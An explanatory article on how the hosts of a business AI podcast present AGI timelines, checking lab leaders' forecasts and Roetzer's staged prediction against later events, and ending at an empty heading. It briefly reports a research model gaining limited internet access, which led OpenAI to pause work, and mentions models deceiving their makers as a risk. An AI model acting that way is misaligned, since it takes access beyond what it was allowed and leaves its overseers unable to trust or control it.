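# How Mike Kaput and Paul Roetzer present AGI timelines to professionals on The Artificial Intelligence Show

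## The show, its hosts and the predictions of AI lab leaders

Paul Roetzer and Mike Kaput host *The Artificial Intelligence Show*, a weekly American podcast about AI for business people, which they started as *The Marketing AI Show*. In its directory listing, they promise to make AI "approachable and actionable" for companies and to spread AI literacy, their term for understanding what AI can do and how to use it at work. Much of an episode covers product launches, funding rounds and lawsuits, but the hosts also regularly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at human level, and when it will arrive. They base their answer largely on what lab leaders say (the heads and chief scientists of the companies with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

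### The hosts and their roles

Roetzer owned a marketing agency, began reading about AI in 2011 after IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!*, founded Marketing AI Institute in 2016 and sold the agency in 2021, as he recounts in the institute's transcript of episode 141 (March 2025). He also runs SmarterX, the institute's parent brand, which has media, events and education divisions, according to Ohio University's *Cathy McPhillips*, a profile of SmarterX's marketing chief. More than 40,000 people have registered for his monthly introductory class, according to SmarterX's *Meet Our Hosts*. Kaput worked at the agency for about ten years and wrote *Marketing Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with Roetzer. As the institute's chief content officer, he uses content to bring in traffic, leads and revenue, according to his staff profile, Marketing AI Institute's *Mike Kaput*.

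Roetzer says he is not an AI researcher. Each week he collects about 40 articles, interviews, papers and posts, and he files whatever concerns AGI in a separate journal. He also mentions private conversations with companies and labs. His views on when AGI will arrive are therefore mostly interpretations of other people's public statements, and listeners can judge how far to trust his views by how well he interprets those statements.

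In a typical segment, Kaput summarises a news item and asks a question, and Roetzer answers at length. Marketing AI Institute's transcript of episode 139, recorded on 10 March 2025, contains a clear example. Kaput introduced "The Government Knows AGI Is Coming", an interview by the *New York Times* opinion writer Ezra Klein with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. He told listeners that both men think AGI is likely within the next few years. He also relayed Klein's account that people in labs and government who used to expect it in five to 15 years had come to expect it in two or three. Then he asked Roetzer what deserved attention in this "kind of unnerving interview". Roetzer described Buchanan's background in cybersecurity, took it as a sign of the government's priorities, and concluded that "nobody has a plan for this".

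The company's written summary of the episode closely follows the wording of Kaput's introduction, and both omit a doubt that Buchanan expressed. In a passage that Roetzer read out a few minutes after the introduction, Buchanan doubted that systems able to do almost any cognitive task would "quite" arrive in the next four years or so, and expected "something like that" instead. Someone who read only the summary would think Buchanan is more certain than he is.

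Kaput says little about his own views on AGI. His longest statement, in Marketing AI Institute's *Reactions to Sam Altman’s Bombshell AI Quote* (episode 87, March 2024), follows a monologue of more than half an hour by Roetzer. Kaput wished for an "AGI survival guide" for the average knowledge worker, himself included. He compared that worker's position to hearing that aliens will land in five years, a figure he used as an illustration, when everything will change and nobody knows how to prepare. He urged listeners not to get stuck on exact figures, and said that if they believed the trend lines were even "directionally correct", change was coming and they should take it seriously.

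Kaput was no more specific in episode 188 (December 2025). According to SmarterX's transcript, he called a claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "pretty grandiose" but worth remembering, because earlier revolutions are a poor guide if this one comes faster and on a larger scale. He expected "some very strange times". In both exchanges he described the direction of change but gave no date or probability for AGI, leaving the dates to Roetzer and the lab leaders.

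### What the hosts mean by AGI

Roetzer complains that the labs keep changing their definitions of AGI. He defines it as a system "generally capable of outperforming the average human at most cognitive tasks", according to Marketing AI Institute's transcript of episode 141. "Generally capable" means that one system can carry its abilities from one domain to another, whereas older AI that learned chess could play only chess. Roetzer defends the "average human" standard by arguing that most companies run on average work, so the useful question is when a single model performs like a B player across marketing, finance, law and other fields. In March 2025, he said models had already reached that level on many individual tasks.

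He put his definition in context using *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg. They grade systems by performance and by generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches that level of performance.

| Level | Name | Performance | Definitions close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Traditional software | |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | |
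| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Roetzer's AGI |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans | Musk's AGI; superintelligence |

Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, defines AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human". Roetzer classifies that as superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their dates for AGI therefore refer to events three levels apart. If capability rises over time, it passes the middle of the human range before the top, so the same view of progress yields an earlier date under Roetzer's definition than under Musk's.

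Taking "average human" literally would make the date earlier again, because the average human has never drafted a contract or closed a company's books. Level 2 compares a model with people who have the relevant skill. Roetzer uses both meanings without distinguishing them, but his examples suggest that he means the average person in the job, which is close to level 2.

The early dates also depend on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. In episode 87, Roetzer said an unexpected breakdown of these laws was one of the things that could halt progress, and noted that neither Hassabis nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected one. A year later he told listeners that the traditional laws still worked but brought smaller gains. By then a newer pattern had also appeared, in which models answer more accurately when they spend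 more computing time reasoning before they reply.

### Lab leaders on the show

The show's interest in AGI timelines grew sharply with a remark by Altman. Adam Brotman, a former chief digital officer of Starbucks, and Andy Sack, a former adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, interviewed him for a book in October 2023. Roetzer and Kaput shared the exchange with listeners in episode 86, in early March 2024. Asked what AGI would mean for consumer brands, Altman replied that AI would handle 95% of what marketers use agencies, strategists and creative professionals for, almost instantly and at almost no cost. He said it would probably also test the results on real or simulated focus groups. He expected AGI in five years, "give or take, maybe slightly longer", but added that no one knew exactly when it would come or what it would mean for society.

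Altman's 95% claim spread more widely than the rest of his remarks. Within a week, Kaput reported, people were calling it "the QUOTE". When Kaput reintroduced it in episode 87, he read out the 95% passage without Altman's date, hedge or definition of AGI, and Marketing AI Institute's written summary omits them too. The definition matters because Altman had told Brotman and Sack that by AGI he meant AI that can "achieve novel scientific breakthroughs on its own", which is far harder than producing competent advertising, and he was describing a world beyond that point when he gave the 95% figure. Roetzer did read out the whole exchange in March 2025. In episode 87, he had also invited listeners to substitute accounting, law, engineering or any other knowledge work for marketing, since Altman spoke of marketing only because his interviewers had asked about it. That is a fair guess at what Altman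 thinks, but his figure was for marketing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted more capable AI at an earlier date. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you "eyeball" the rate of improvement, it makes you think we will reach what he calls powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. In the same interview he said he expected models to surpass the highest professional level within a few years. Roetzer mentioned in episode 141 that Amodei had hedged, and then restated the remark as a one-to-two-year timeline for AI smarter than people with PhDs "at everything". This is firmer than what Amodei said, but hardly firmer than his company's position. Kaput had reported in episode 139 that Anthropic, in its recommendations to the US government, expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

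Episode 188, the last of 2025, has two long segments on Google DeepMind's own podcast, in which the mathematician Hannah Fry interviews the company's leaders. The hosts reported no AGI date from Hassabis. According to Kaput's summary, he argued that the path to AGI leads beyond language models to world models, which simulate physical cause and effect. He said that DeepMind puts half its resources into scaling and half into new ideas. He also said that the transition would be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution, a claim Kaput found grandiose.

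Roetzer had listened to the interview twice and spent much of his time on what Hassabis thinks current models still lack. They have "jagged intelligence", performing at PhD level on some tasks and below high-school level on others, and they stop learning after release. Hassabis had seen no wall in scaling, though perhaps some diminishing returns. These limits are reasons for caution about early dates, and Roetzer reported them fairly.

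Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, was more exact. He gives a 50-50 chance of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028, a forecast Kaput traced back to 2009. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks a typical human can. (SmarterX's machine-generated transcript has "atypical", which reverses the meaning.) Full AGI could follow within a decade. Roetzer at one point gave the year for minimal AGI as 2029 instead of 2028, and neither host remarked on the difference.

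Legg's proposed test is stricter than the word "minimal" suggests. A team would spend a month or two with the system, with access to its internals, searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. If they found one, the system would not be AGI. Roetzer's definition requires only *most* tasks, so given the same progress in AI, a system would meet his definition before Legg's.

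A 50% chance of AGI by 2028 leaves a 50% chance that it comes later or never. Roetzer repeated the odds correctly, but when Kaput remarked that DeepMind was ending the year on AGI predictions, he answered that its leaders "know" AGI is near, which implies much more certainty than even odds. He also said openly that he hopes Hassabis and Legg get there first, because he trusts Hassabis to call the other labs together when it happens. AGI was a lead topic again a month later. StationLM's *Discussed On*, an index of podcast episodes, has "AGI Talk at Davos" as the first item in the title of episode 193, from 27 January 2026.

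### Whether the leaders' agreement is evidence

In episode 141, Roetzer concluded from statements like these that either the people at the labs are all wrong or AGI is coming "really fast", faster than businesses, the economy and schools are preparing for. Two weeks earlier, in his newsletter and in episode 139, he had put it more mildly, saying that either they are all wrong or "we should be doing more to prepare". Unlike the later version, which is a claim about when AGI will arrive, the milder one requires only a fair chance that the leaders are right. Roetzer falls back on the milder version when he allows that AGI may take five years, or seven, or never come.

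The inference is weak as a claim about dates, first because not "all" of the leaders agree. In episode 87 Roetzer said the leaders expect AGI between 2028 and 2030, "not Yann LeCun, but everybody else". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models need to learn as toddlers do, who find out by watching and touching that a stove burns before they have words for it. He meant this as an objection. Roetzer explained it, then made it a milestone in his own forecast, predicting, perhaps correctly, that large amounts of real and synthetic video would help to close the gap.

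The leaders who do agree have not reached their views independently. Roetzer points out that top researchers move between the labs, go to the same parties in San Francisco and talk to each other all the time, and that the labs pursue the same basic ideas. He treats this as a reason to trust their predictions, since such people have seen everything there is to see. But it also means that each additional leader who agrees adds little evidence. If five forecasters each have an even chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 32. If all five rely on a single premise, such as that scaling will keep working, the chance is one in two. Klein, whom Roetzer quoted as a further voice, was partly reporting what lab staff had told him, so his account partly repeats theirs. This shared testimony has some value, because lab leaders see models that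 outsiders do not, but it should count as about one source.

Lab leaders may also have a financial motive for their predictions. Both hosts dismissed this in Altman's case. Kaput thought Altman needed no more publicity, and Roetzer said Altman deeply believed his prediction and was not trying to sell ChatGPT licences. They may well be right, but a sincere belief can also help someone raise capital. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised money on the strength of a prediction. Kaput reported in episode 139 that it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, with 20 employees and no product.

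Musk is the leader whose dates Roetzer does discount. Musk had said that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year or within two years". Roetzer told listeners that Musk exaggerates timelines "quite dramatically" and has promised full self-driving since about 2016, but usually turns out to be right that something is technically possible. Roetzer based this discount on Musk's record, and he might have asked about the other leaders' records too.

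*Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, lists three predictions for 2025 that had not come true two weeks into January 2026: Musk's that chatbots would become smarter than humans, Altman's that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year. Altman's published sentence, which Roetzer read out in episode 141, was more careful than the paper's version. Altman wrote that OpenAI believed that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" (systems that take actions towards a goal) join the workforce.

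In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and judged the leaders more favorably. He found that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Nearly everyone else underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

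The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. If AGI means novel scientific breakthroughs, as Altman told Brotman and Sack, AI has come a long way towards it in mathematics at least, well within his five years. But Todd also found no large effect on employment or GDP so far. Progress has been slower on the other half of Altman's remark, in which AI takes over nearly all the work that an industry buys in.

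Todd's rule of thumb multiplies a predicted wait by one to three. Applied to AGI, it would turn Altman's five years from October 2023 into five to 15 years, or 2028 to 2038. Amodei's 2026, about two years off when he spoke, could slip to the end of 2030. Todd does not extend the rule this far, and a ratio from short-range predictions may not hold for long-range ones. The results still give an idea of the range between "all wrong" and "really fast".

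Experts surveyed expect AGI much later than lab leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

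Part of the gap comes from differences in what was being predicted. The institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is roughly DeepMind's level 3 in every desk job at once, with a price limit. Someone could consistently expect Legg's minimal AGI in 2028 and this system in the 2040s. But Amodei's threshold was at least as high as the institute's and his date was more than 20 years earlier, so he and the panel disagree about how fast AI improves.

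On that question, recent results have counted against the panel. Todd, who joined it in August 2025 and was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The best score had reached 94% by September. In spring 2026 the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

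None of this establishes that AGI will arrive when the lab leaders predict, but Roetzer's milder version does not depend on their dates. Based on the panel's figures and its high bar for AGI, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about one in five (25% of 80%), which is probably enough to justify some planning.

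## Roetzer's AI timeline and how it has held up

Roetzer has also used the lab leaders' statements to make his own five-stage forecast, which ends in AGI. He gave the first version in March 2024 and revised it in March 2025. By December 2026, enough time had passed to check the earlier stages against events.

### A forecast drafted on a plane

Altman's remark about marketing work had worried many listeners, and some concluded that AGI was a few years from taking everyone's jobs. The following Monday, Roetzer spent about four uninterrupted hours in an airport and on a flight to Miami outlining what might happen next. He recorded episode 87 from his hotel room that afternoon, and Kaput heard the outline for the first time during the recording. In Marketing AI Institute's transcript, *The AI Show Episode 87*, Roetzer admits that even "first draft" may be too generous a name for the outline.

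Roetzer dislikes "futurist stuff" and thinks predicting ten years ahead is futile. When people ask him about the distant future, he tells them he can forecast only 12 to 18 months ahead "with reasonable confidence." But in episode 87 he went as far as 2030, because he wanted to work out when Altman's remark would start to come true, to the point where people noticed a change in their lives and careers. He expected no such change in 2024, and he warned that he was less confident about later years.

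Roetzer pieces his timeline together from what labs and researchers say. Before the first version, he had listened to at least six podcast interviews in a week, including ones with Altman and LeCun. For the second, he reviewed a year of entries in his AGI journal. He used no model or calculation to reach the dates, so they carry over whatever assumptions the lab leaders share. According to Marketing AI Institute's transcript of episode 141, he thinks the labs have a good idea of what their models will do in the next 12 months, but that most of them don't know what will happen in 18 to 24 months. That is a weak basis for dates four or five years away, and he called the first version "an incomplete AI timeline" for that reason.

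### The two versions

| Stage | Version 1 (March 2024) | Version 2 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model advances | From 2024 | 2025 |
| Multimodal AI (text, images, audio and video in one model) | 2025 to 2026 | 2025 to 2026 |
| AI agents | 2025 to 2027 | 2025 to 2027 |
| Robotics | 2026 to 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
| AGI | 2028 to 2030 | 2027 to 2030 |

The stages overlap, and each one depends on those before it. Language models learn to handle images and video, models that can see a screen can operate a computer, and the same models control robots. Roetzer expected the last stage to bring new science, wide disruption of work, and companies made up largely of AI agents. He described these companies using an image from Sutskever, who had imagined an AI organisation whose parts cooperate like bees in a hive. Roetzer said in episode 87 that models would probably be 1,000 to one million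 times more capable by 2029 or 2030 than in 2024, but nobody can check that figure because capability has no agreed unit.

Roetzer moved the start of the AGI stage a year earlier but left the end at 2030, so the midpoint of the range moved only six months earlier, to the beginning of 2029. Because a year had also passed, the wait until that midpoint fell from a little over five years to a little under four.

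He had several reasons for the change. Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, offered a second way to improve AI as gains from the older scaling laws slowed. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had built a strong model more efficiently than its American rivals, which pushed them to move faster. The new US administration favoured investment in energy and data centres, wanted less regulation and intended to beat China. Lab leaders had also sounded more confident since the summer of 2024 that AGI was near.

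The last reason adds less than the others, because the leaders' confidence presumably came in part from the same reasoning models. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and makes a podcast about AI, describes how short timelines gained support after the first reasoning models, lost it later in 2025 and regained it in early 2026. Roetzer revised his timeline during the first of these shifts, when many others were also shortening theirs.

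In both versions he listed things that could change the dates. Progress could speed up with better algorithms, cheaper computing, another scaling law, more chip factories outside Taiwan, or more power plants and data centres, though he thought the United States had too few electricians to build the last two. He expected the government to fund AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, perhaps without telling the public. He also follows nuclear fusion and quantum computing, but acknowledged that either could be decades away.

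Roetzer lists just as many things that could slow or stop AI progress, including a disaster or an attack that cuts off the supply of chips, shortages of chips and energy, an end to scaling, models that deceive their makers, copyright lawsuits, a catastrophe that people blame on AI, a public revolt, and a halt by the labs themselves. In 2024 he thought laws and politics were the most likely to slow progress. A year later he had moved them well down the list because of the new administration, and he rated a public revolt "pretty high". In 2024 he most firmly dismissed the possibility that companies would find no value in AI, saying he would bet his own wealth against it.

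These lists are useful to a company deciding what to watch. But Roetzer gave almost no probabilities for the items and did not say how far any of them would move the dates. If AGI is late, at least one item will almost certainly have happened, and it will be hard to tell whether it caused the delay.

### The odds, and what would count as a miss

In Episode 141, Roetzer gave a "greater than 50% chance" that a lab would claim AGI within one to two years. He suggested that economists should be planning for largely autonomous enterprises, and the upheaval they would bring, if the chance of seeing them by the end of the decade was "like 20 to 30%". A few sentences later, he said he believed there was "a strong probability".

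The figure for a lab claiming AGI is compatible with either of the others, since a lab can claim AGI without having it. Roetzer said he did not know whether the claim would be true or whether people would agree with it. He had just endorsed everything in an article by the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who expected such a claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, and then arguments over definitions.

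Of the other two statements, the one giving "20 to 30%" seems to be a hypothetical rather than Roetzer's own estimate. He introduced the figure with "if you said to someone" and argued that even a chance of that size would justify planning. If it were his own estimate, it would conflict with the other statement, because a 25% chance is not a strong probability. His own estimate was therefore probably above 50%, though he did not give a number, and it would be a mistake to quote "20 to 30%" as his probability of AGI.

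It is harder to say when the timeline would be wrong. Roetzer told listeners that they were unprepared even if the timeline was "just off by a couple years", and that it would not matter if people never agreed that AGI had arrived, because the models would keep improving. That may be sensible advice, but it makes the forecast hard to refute. One could take "a couple years" literally and allow two years beyond 2030. On any reasonable reading, the forecast will then have failed if no single system outperforms the average worker at most cognitive tasks by the end of 2032. It would also be wrong if AGI arrived before 2027.

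The early end of Roetzer's range has since become less clear. In *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here's Why*, a December 2025 Marketing AI Institute article, Kaput paraphrased the range as 2026 to 2030. Roetzer's own words in the article are less specific: "It may be 2030, it may be sooner, it may be later." Neither man explained why the range now began a year earlier than in episode 141.

Roetzer returned to the subject in a January 2026 episode whose main segment was called "How Close Are We to AGI?". He gave no new date but said, according to SmarterX's transcript, that people who follow AI closely could once see 18 to 24 months ahead and could now see "probably like three to six months". If he is right, his dates for the later stages deserve less weight than they did when he gave them. The hosts discussed listeners' reactions a week later. According to SmarterX's *Our AGI Episode Struck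 a Nerve*, the lesson of that discussion was that it "didn't matter" whether the latest Claude model counted as AGI.

### The forecast against events

Roetzer's prediction that a lab would claim AGI has come true, if a hedged claim counts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over 17 months after episode 141. The company says the model likely marks the onset of AGI, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing with the words quoted in that title. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). But he said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

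Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had made the claim without such hedges in March 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, but Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. Anyone who insists on a formal declaration by a lab can leave the question open until March 2027. Still, it would be a stretch to call the forecast wrong after Brockman's remarks. Roetzer deserves modest credit for it, since he put the odds only somewhere above even and was predicting what companies would say. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test.

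His clearest miss was the release date of GPT-5. In March 2024, he had heard on another podcast that OpenAI had finished training the model and would release it between May and July. "I think it's going to be sooner than that," he said. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year later than he predicted. The prediction fell within the 12 to 18 months for which he claimed reasonable confidence. He was partly right about what the models could do, because he had expected that generation to reason better, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024 under another name. When he reviewed the timeline in March 2025, he did not mention GPT-5, which was then at least eight months overdue, and said there was nothing in the timeline that he "just got completely wrong".

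Roetzer's predictions about AI agents held up better. In 2024 he compared agents to GPT-1 and GPT-2, early language models of little practical use, and expected mostly demonstrations that year. In 2025 he predicted heavy marketing, confusion about what agents were, and slow adoption by large companies, which would worry about software that can see everything on an employee's screen. He told listeners not to assume that agents would take everybody's job within a year.

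Agents then improved quickly, first in programming. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model completes at least half the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. Kaput reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours. He added that the figure was doubling about every seven months, which was the long-run average. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, or four and a half months. Going from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, or 21 months at the slower rate and a little over 13 at the faster one. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, according to AGI Society. All this falls within the 2025 to 2027 window Roetzer had given for agents.

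In its introduction to the same January episode, SmarterX made an impressive result sound bigger than it was. It said a Google engineer claimed that Claude did "a year's worth of work in a single hour". The engineer, Jaana Dogan, had written that Claude generated in an hour what her team had built in the previous year, but she then explained that she was building "a toy version" to evaluate the tool. Roetzer read out that explanation too.

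It is too early to judge the robotics stage, which began in 2026, because Roetzer expected narrow uses first and widespread commercial use only from about 2028 to 2030. He thought people were exaggerating how soon humanoid robots would affect daily life, and suggested that general-purpose household robots might come in the following decade.

He also predicted in March 2025 that within two years someone would train a model and decide it was too dangerous to release. He listed a halt over catastrophic risks among the factors that could slow AI progress, and said he thought Anthropic would stop then but some other labs would not. OpenAI has since paused some of its work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that on 18 August the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. From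 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company recounts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Roetzer was right to take a voluntary halt seriously. But these two halts were far too short to shift a timeline he measures in years, and pausing work on a model is different from deciding never to release it.

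Roetzer lists public backlash among the things that could slow AI progress. In the last episode of 2025, Kaput said he had a "nagging feeling" that this backlash would become real in 2026, according to SmarterX's transcript. In the US midterm elections that November, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Kaput's prediction was right, though so far the backlash has changed politics more than it has slowed the labs.

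### New science without mass job losses

The most important test of the timeline is Roetzer's own description of AGI. In both versions, he said the signs of its arrival would be AI making discoveries that go beyond its training data and disrupting work on a wide scale.

In episode 87, Roetzer distinguished new science from a faster search through existing data. He expected the faster search to produce medical breakthroughs within a year or two, and gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example. He called new mathematical formulas or a solution to nuclear fusion "Einstein level stuff" that was "probably not possible until we get to AGI".

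AI has now reached that mark in mathematics, with the hundreds of open problems that Todd counts. In September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it.

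The evidence on Roetzer's predictions about work is mixed. In December 2025 he said he had a "very, very high degree of confidence" in significant job disruption in early 2026, and that people graduating that spring would have a hard time. His prediction about graduates was more accurate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

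Roetzer suspects that companies give other reasons for layoffs caused by AI. Some may, but the lost jobs would still show up in employment figures. Individual layoff announcements are weaker evidence because job cuts can have many causes. For example, SmarterX's notes for a January 2026 episode list a report that Amazon planned thousands more corporate job cuts.

So discoveries have appeared, at least in mathematics, but disruption to work mostly has not. Roetzer had expected them together. "Once we hit AGI, everything is reset," he said in episode 87, though he expected disruption to office work to become tangible in 2025 and 2026, well before any Einstein-level discovery. Instead, the discoveries he thought hardest came early, while the disruption has so far fallen mainly on young people looking for their first jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* has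 a similar pairing in its list of evidence, where "AI still struggles to run a business" comes just before a breakthrough in mathematics.

One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. There is no such test for a marketing plan or a legal strategy. Roetzer's own company, SmarterX, ran into this problem. He said in December 2025 that AI research tools could do in 10 to 15 minutes what would probably have taken 10 to 15 hours, but that the company could not rely on them until it had someone to verify the results. It hired a person to do that.

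Slow adoption is another reason, and Roetzer had allowed for it. He told listeners in episode 141 that AGI would not disrupt every industry on arrival, since some companies had still not worked out what to do with ChatGPT after more than two years. Allowing for this delay makes the forecast more realistic, but it also means that nobody can use job losses to date the arrival of AGI, because they could follow it by years or come from weaker AI that companies have learned to use.

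The date therefore depends on the criterion. If producing new science is enough, AGI arrived in 2026, somewhat earlier than the second version of the timeline allowed and about two years earlier than the first. If AGI also requires wide disruption of work, the forecast is still open, and 2027 to 2030 remains possible. Roetzer's formal definition does not settle the date because it requires neither new science nor disruption. The average human does not prove theorems, and a system could outperform the average worker at most tasks long before employers reorganised around it. The definition also requires a single system, and OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model than the one it released.

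For the show's audience, the effect on work is a more useful test of the timeline. Roetzer began the timeline by asking when people's careers would noticeably change. In episode 87 he also dropped his line, often repeated by others, that AI won't replace marketers but marketers who use AI will replace those who don't. He thought it would hold through 2024 and perhaps 2025, but that companies would need fewer people by 2026 or 2027. The French headcount figures do not show that yet, though his forecast runs to the end of 2027.

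## Situational Awareness on the show

Three months after Roetzer gave his first timeline, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays that used numbers to argue for an earlier AGI date than Roetzer's. Roetzer took the essays as support for his own forecast. He also told listeners how likely he thought Aschenbrenner was to be right, which he rarely does with other people's predictions.

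### Aschenbrenner and his argument

Aschenbrenner was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At OpenAI he worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company fired him in April 2024, allegedly for leaking confidential information. He says he had only asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document. On 4 June he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. The title refers to the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, who he thinks understand what is coming.

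*Situational Awareness* measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Its first chapter, "From GPT-4 to AGI", estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. It estimates that better algorithms add a gain of about the same size by getting equal performance from less computing, which brings the total to about tenfold a year.

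| Source of growth | Trend per year | Four years at trend | Aschenbrenner's estimate for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.5 orders | 2 orders (100 times) | 2 very likely, close to 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 0.5 orders | 2 orders (100 times) | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Both | 1 order (10 times) | 4 orders (10,000 times) | 3 to 6, best guess 5 (100,000 times) |

Growth of ten times a year for four years comes to a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's best guess is ten times higher, apparently because he assumes that someone will build a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion by the end of 2027. He puts the growth between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of at least 30,000. The difference matters to his argument because the trend alone would not produce another jump that large by 2027.

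Aschenbrenner also expects gains from "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps from models. For example, a model that has to answer immediately does worse at mathematics than one that can work through the steps. On one set of agent tasks, better training and tools raised the score of the same underlying GPT-4 model from 5% to nearly 40%. He expects future models to learn a company's context as a new employee does, work on a problem for the equivalent of weeks, and operate a computer, which would make them a "drop-in remote worker". He admits that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as the others.

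Aschenbrenner reasoned from these numbers to AGI by analogy. If the last jump took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, another jump of the same size should take them to the level of PhDs and other experts. By AGI he meant AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. This is a higher standard than Roetzer's, which is the average human, yet Aschenbrenner expected AI to meet it sooner. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but wrote that "the error bars are large" and that progress might stall if the labs ran out of text to train on.

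The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. In the Situational Awareness chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the labs could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He thinks these automated researchers could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one, or five more orders of magnitude at half an order a year. He expects this speed-up to be far smaller than the millionfold increase in research effort because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. Allowing for a year or two of delay, he expects the tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

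### What the hosts made of it

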